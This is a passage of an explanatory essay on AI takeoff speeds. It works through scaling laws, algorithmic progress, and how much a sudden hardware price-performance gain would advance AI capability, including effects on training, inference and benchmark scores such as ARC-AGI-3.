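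Most feedback is much weaker than that. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, if Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on web searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes very slightly sooner. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common but rarely come to dominate anything. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) also finds too little support for the growth that an intelligence explosion would need. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that an AI's ability to learn quickly from data is not evidence that researchers will quickly discover how to build it. None of this rules out strong feedback from an AI that can do most AI research, since such an AI would affect far more than 0.5% of the work.

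Yudkowsky proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that each side write down its return-on-investment curves, so that historical data could prove the curves wrong. AI researchers have since measured such a curve for computing.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates the size of a training run to the quality of the resulting model. Researchers usually measure quality by loss. If a language model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a lower loss means better predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula:

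loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is not perfectly predictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and the best way to use ten times as many is to increase both N and D by a factor of about 3.2. The table starts from the paper's largest model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

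| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times as much | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 times as much | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.78 | 16.9% |

Capability follows the logarithm of compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute brings a gain of similar size, though the gains slowly shrink. An improvement of one percentage point can make a model much better at difficult tasks, because a long answer takes hundreds of tokens and the model predicts each one a little better. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) got somewhat different constants when they reconstructed the data, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

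Researchers need test results to learn which tasks a model can do, because the loss doesn't measure this. If an overall test score rises by the same number of points each year while compute multiplies by the same factor, the score also follows the logarithm of compute. Test scores and compute have roughly followed this pattern in recent years, although better algorithms also contributed to the gains.

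### A tenfold gain overnight

If price-performance rises tenfold, a developer can buy ten times as much training compute for the same money. The formula for years ahead, with no elapsed time to subtract, converts that increase into years of growth.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A tenfold gain in compute therefore equals about 1.4 years of growth at that rate (ln(10) / ln(5)). But algorithms also improve, so each operation achieves more each year. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define effective compute as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms add a threefold gain a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the tenfold gain equals about 0.85 years of growth.

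| Overnight gain | At the growth rate of chip price-performance (49% a year) | At that of training compute (5-fold) | At that of effective compute (15-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.8 years | 1.4 years | 0.85 years |
| 1,000-fold | 17 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

A thousandfold gain in price-performance would equal more than ten years of progress at the past rate, which is enough to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. The same gain would advance AI capability by less than three years, because better chips supply only a small part of its yearly growth. Price-performance rises about 1.5-fold a year, while training compute grows fivefold, mostly because developers spend more and train for longer.

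The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, but it changes the answer less than one might expect. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halved every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table converts these into yearly gains.

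| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | 10-fold jump is worth | 1,000-fold jump is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Training compute alone | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–19 | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.8-fold | Language models, slow end | 1.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 3-fold | Language models, near the central estimate | 0.85 years | 2.6 years |
| 5.3-fold | Language models, fast end | 0.7 years | 2.1 years |

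A jump would equal more years of ordinary progress if that progress slowed. Developers can't multiply their spending several times every year for long. If spending stayed flat while chips and algorithms kept improving at current rates, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year. The tenfold gain would then equal 1.5 years of growth, and the thousandfold gain 4.6 years.

The calculation also assumes that the whole cost of training falls tenfold, but chips are only part of that cost. If chips made up half, and the rest went on buildings, networks and electricity, a tenfold fall in chip prices would cut a $100 million bill to $55 million. The same budget would then buy only 1.8 times as much training.

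A further problem with a thousandfold gain is that the model would need about 32 times as much text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a model needing 32 times as much would require nearly 500 trillion. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. Developers could reuse text, generate more with existing models, or have models practise on tasks with checkable answers. No one knows whether these substitutes work as well at that scale, so the 2.6-year figure is less certain than the 0.85-year figure.

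### What the gain means in index points

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 0.85 years of progress would add 12 or 13 points, and 2.6 years would add 36 to 38.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. A tenfold hardware gain would add 12 points, more than the eight between o1 and GPT-5 but less than the 17 between GPT-5 and Astra. An overnight gain of that size would still stand out, because other models raised the record in smaller steps between these releases. A thousandfold gain would add nearly as much as the 41-point rise from GPT-4 to Astra.

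These conversions are probably too high because they attribute the whole rise in the index to training compute and algorithms. Since 2024, developers have also taught models to reason at length before they answer, which uses more computing each time the model runs. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. At the earlier rate of about eight points a year, the tenfold gain would add only about seven points and the thousandfold gain about 20. The practical value of a point also varies, so a ten-point rise might change little in one line of work but make AI usable for the first time in another.

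AI progress can be dangerously fast without any jump. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, models a loop in which better AI automates more work, which attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog summary, he predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson adds that the change could take less than a year even if progress is smooth.

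A hardware jump during that period would shorten it. If effective compute grew at a steady 15-fold a year, it would grow about 3,400-fold in three years. A tenfold jump would cut the three years to a little over two, and a thousandfold jump would cut them to about five months. These reductions are rough, because Davidson expects growth to speed up, so the total gap could be larger. The same jump would matter much less if it came ten years earlier, when nobody was close to either level.

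### From a cheaper chip to a better model

So far we have assumed that the new hardware arrives everywhere overnight. In practice, the effect on supply depends on how the price of computing falls. If each chip costs the same as before and does ten times the work, factories can keep making the same number. If each chip does the same work for a tenth of the price, developers need ten times as many chips, and ten times as much memory and space, to get the full benefit.

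Developers also keep their old machines. Suppose a company owns one unit of computing and buys another each year. When the new chips arrive, the same money buys ten units a year.

| Time since the new chips arrived | Computing with old chips | Computing with new chips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25 | 3.5 | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | 2 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 2 years | 3 | 21 | 7-fold |

The company still has not reached a tenfold gain after two years. It could put all its new chips into one training run and leave other work to the old ones, so that its largest model would benefit sooner.

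A limited electricity supply can delay the gain for longer. If the new chips are ten times cheaper per operation but use as much energy per operation as the old ones, a data centre that already uses all its power can't do any more work. If they use a quarter of the energy, it can do at most four times as much until the owner finds more power. Such a mismatch is quite likely, because price-performance and energy efficiency have often improved at different rates.

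The chips also need software that uses them well. Programmers needed months to improve it even for Nvidia's H100, which was similar to the chip before it, and an unfamiliar design would probably take longer. A large training run can then last several months, and the developer usually tests and adjusts the model before release.

These delays spread the lead out over time but don't cancel it. If the extra 12 or 13 points reached the index over 18 months, the best score would rise by about 23 points a year instead of 14 or 15, and then return to its old pace. Someone watching the index would see a period of fast growth and might not connect it with hardware.

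### Running existing models

Cheaper computing can help people who run existing models much sooner than it leads to new ones, because they don't have to train anything. Once the software works on the new chips, a tenfold drop in the price of computing lets an operator serve ten times as many users for the same money, or run ten times as many copies of a model on a problem. The model's weights stay the same, so a single answer of the same length is no better than before.

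More attempts can still raise the quality of the result. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 20% of the time, and a test shows whether a solution works. If better hardware lets the user make ten independent attempts for the former price of one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Real gains are usually smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, and without a reliable test the user would not know which answer to choose.

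This is the most plausible way a hardware jump could cause a sudden jump in performance. It would affect work with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, more than work that depends on judgment. The new hardware would also need faster memory to speed up answers for a single user.

AI research might gain most, because developers could use the extra copies to test ideas for better algorithms. If that raised algorithmic progress from threefold to fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 25-fold a year instead of 15-fold. After a few years, this faster growth would outweigh the original jump. But experiments also need computing power and time to run, so ten times as many AI researchers would not produce ideas ten times as fast.

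### A leap in scores without a leap in hardware

Test scores can rise sharply without a jump in hardware. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, the shared software setup the foundation uses to compare models.

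Hardware progress over those six months was far too small to explain this by itself. At 49% a year, price-performance rises about 22% in half a year. At their usual rates, training compute would grow 2.2-fold in that time and effective compute about fourfold. Replacing every B200 in OpenAI's training cluster with Nvidia's new Rubin chip would have increased its computing power about 3.5-fold, according to the advertised figures. That is less than half a year's growth in effective compute, and is worth six or seven points on Epoch AI's index.

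A modest improvement in skill can still raise the score on a test like this a lot. Suppose a game requires ten correct decisions in a row. A player who gets each one right 60% of the time wins about 0.6% of games, while one who gets each right 95% of the time wins about 60%. The real games differ in length and difficulty, but most tests have some range in which a moderate gain in skill produces a large gain in score. Astra was much closer to trend on the broader index. If the best score had risen 14 or 15 points a year from GPT-5's, it would have been about 166 in September, and Astra scored 167.

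Software made a large difference even with the model held fixed. On the day it reported Astra's score of 62.7%, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during a long game, and Astra scored 99.9%.
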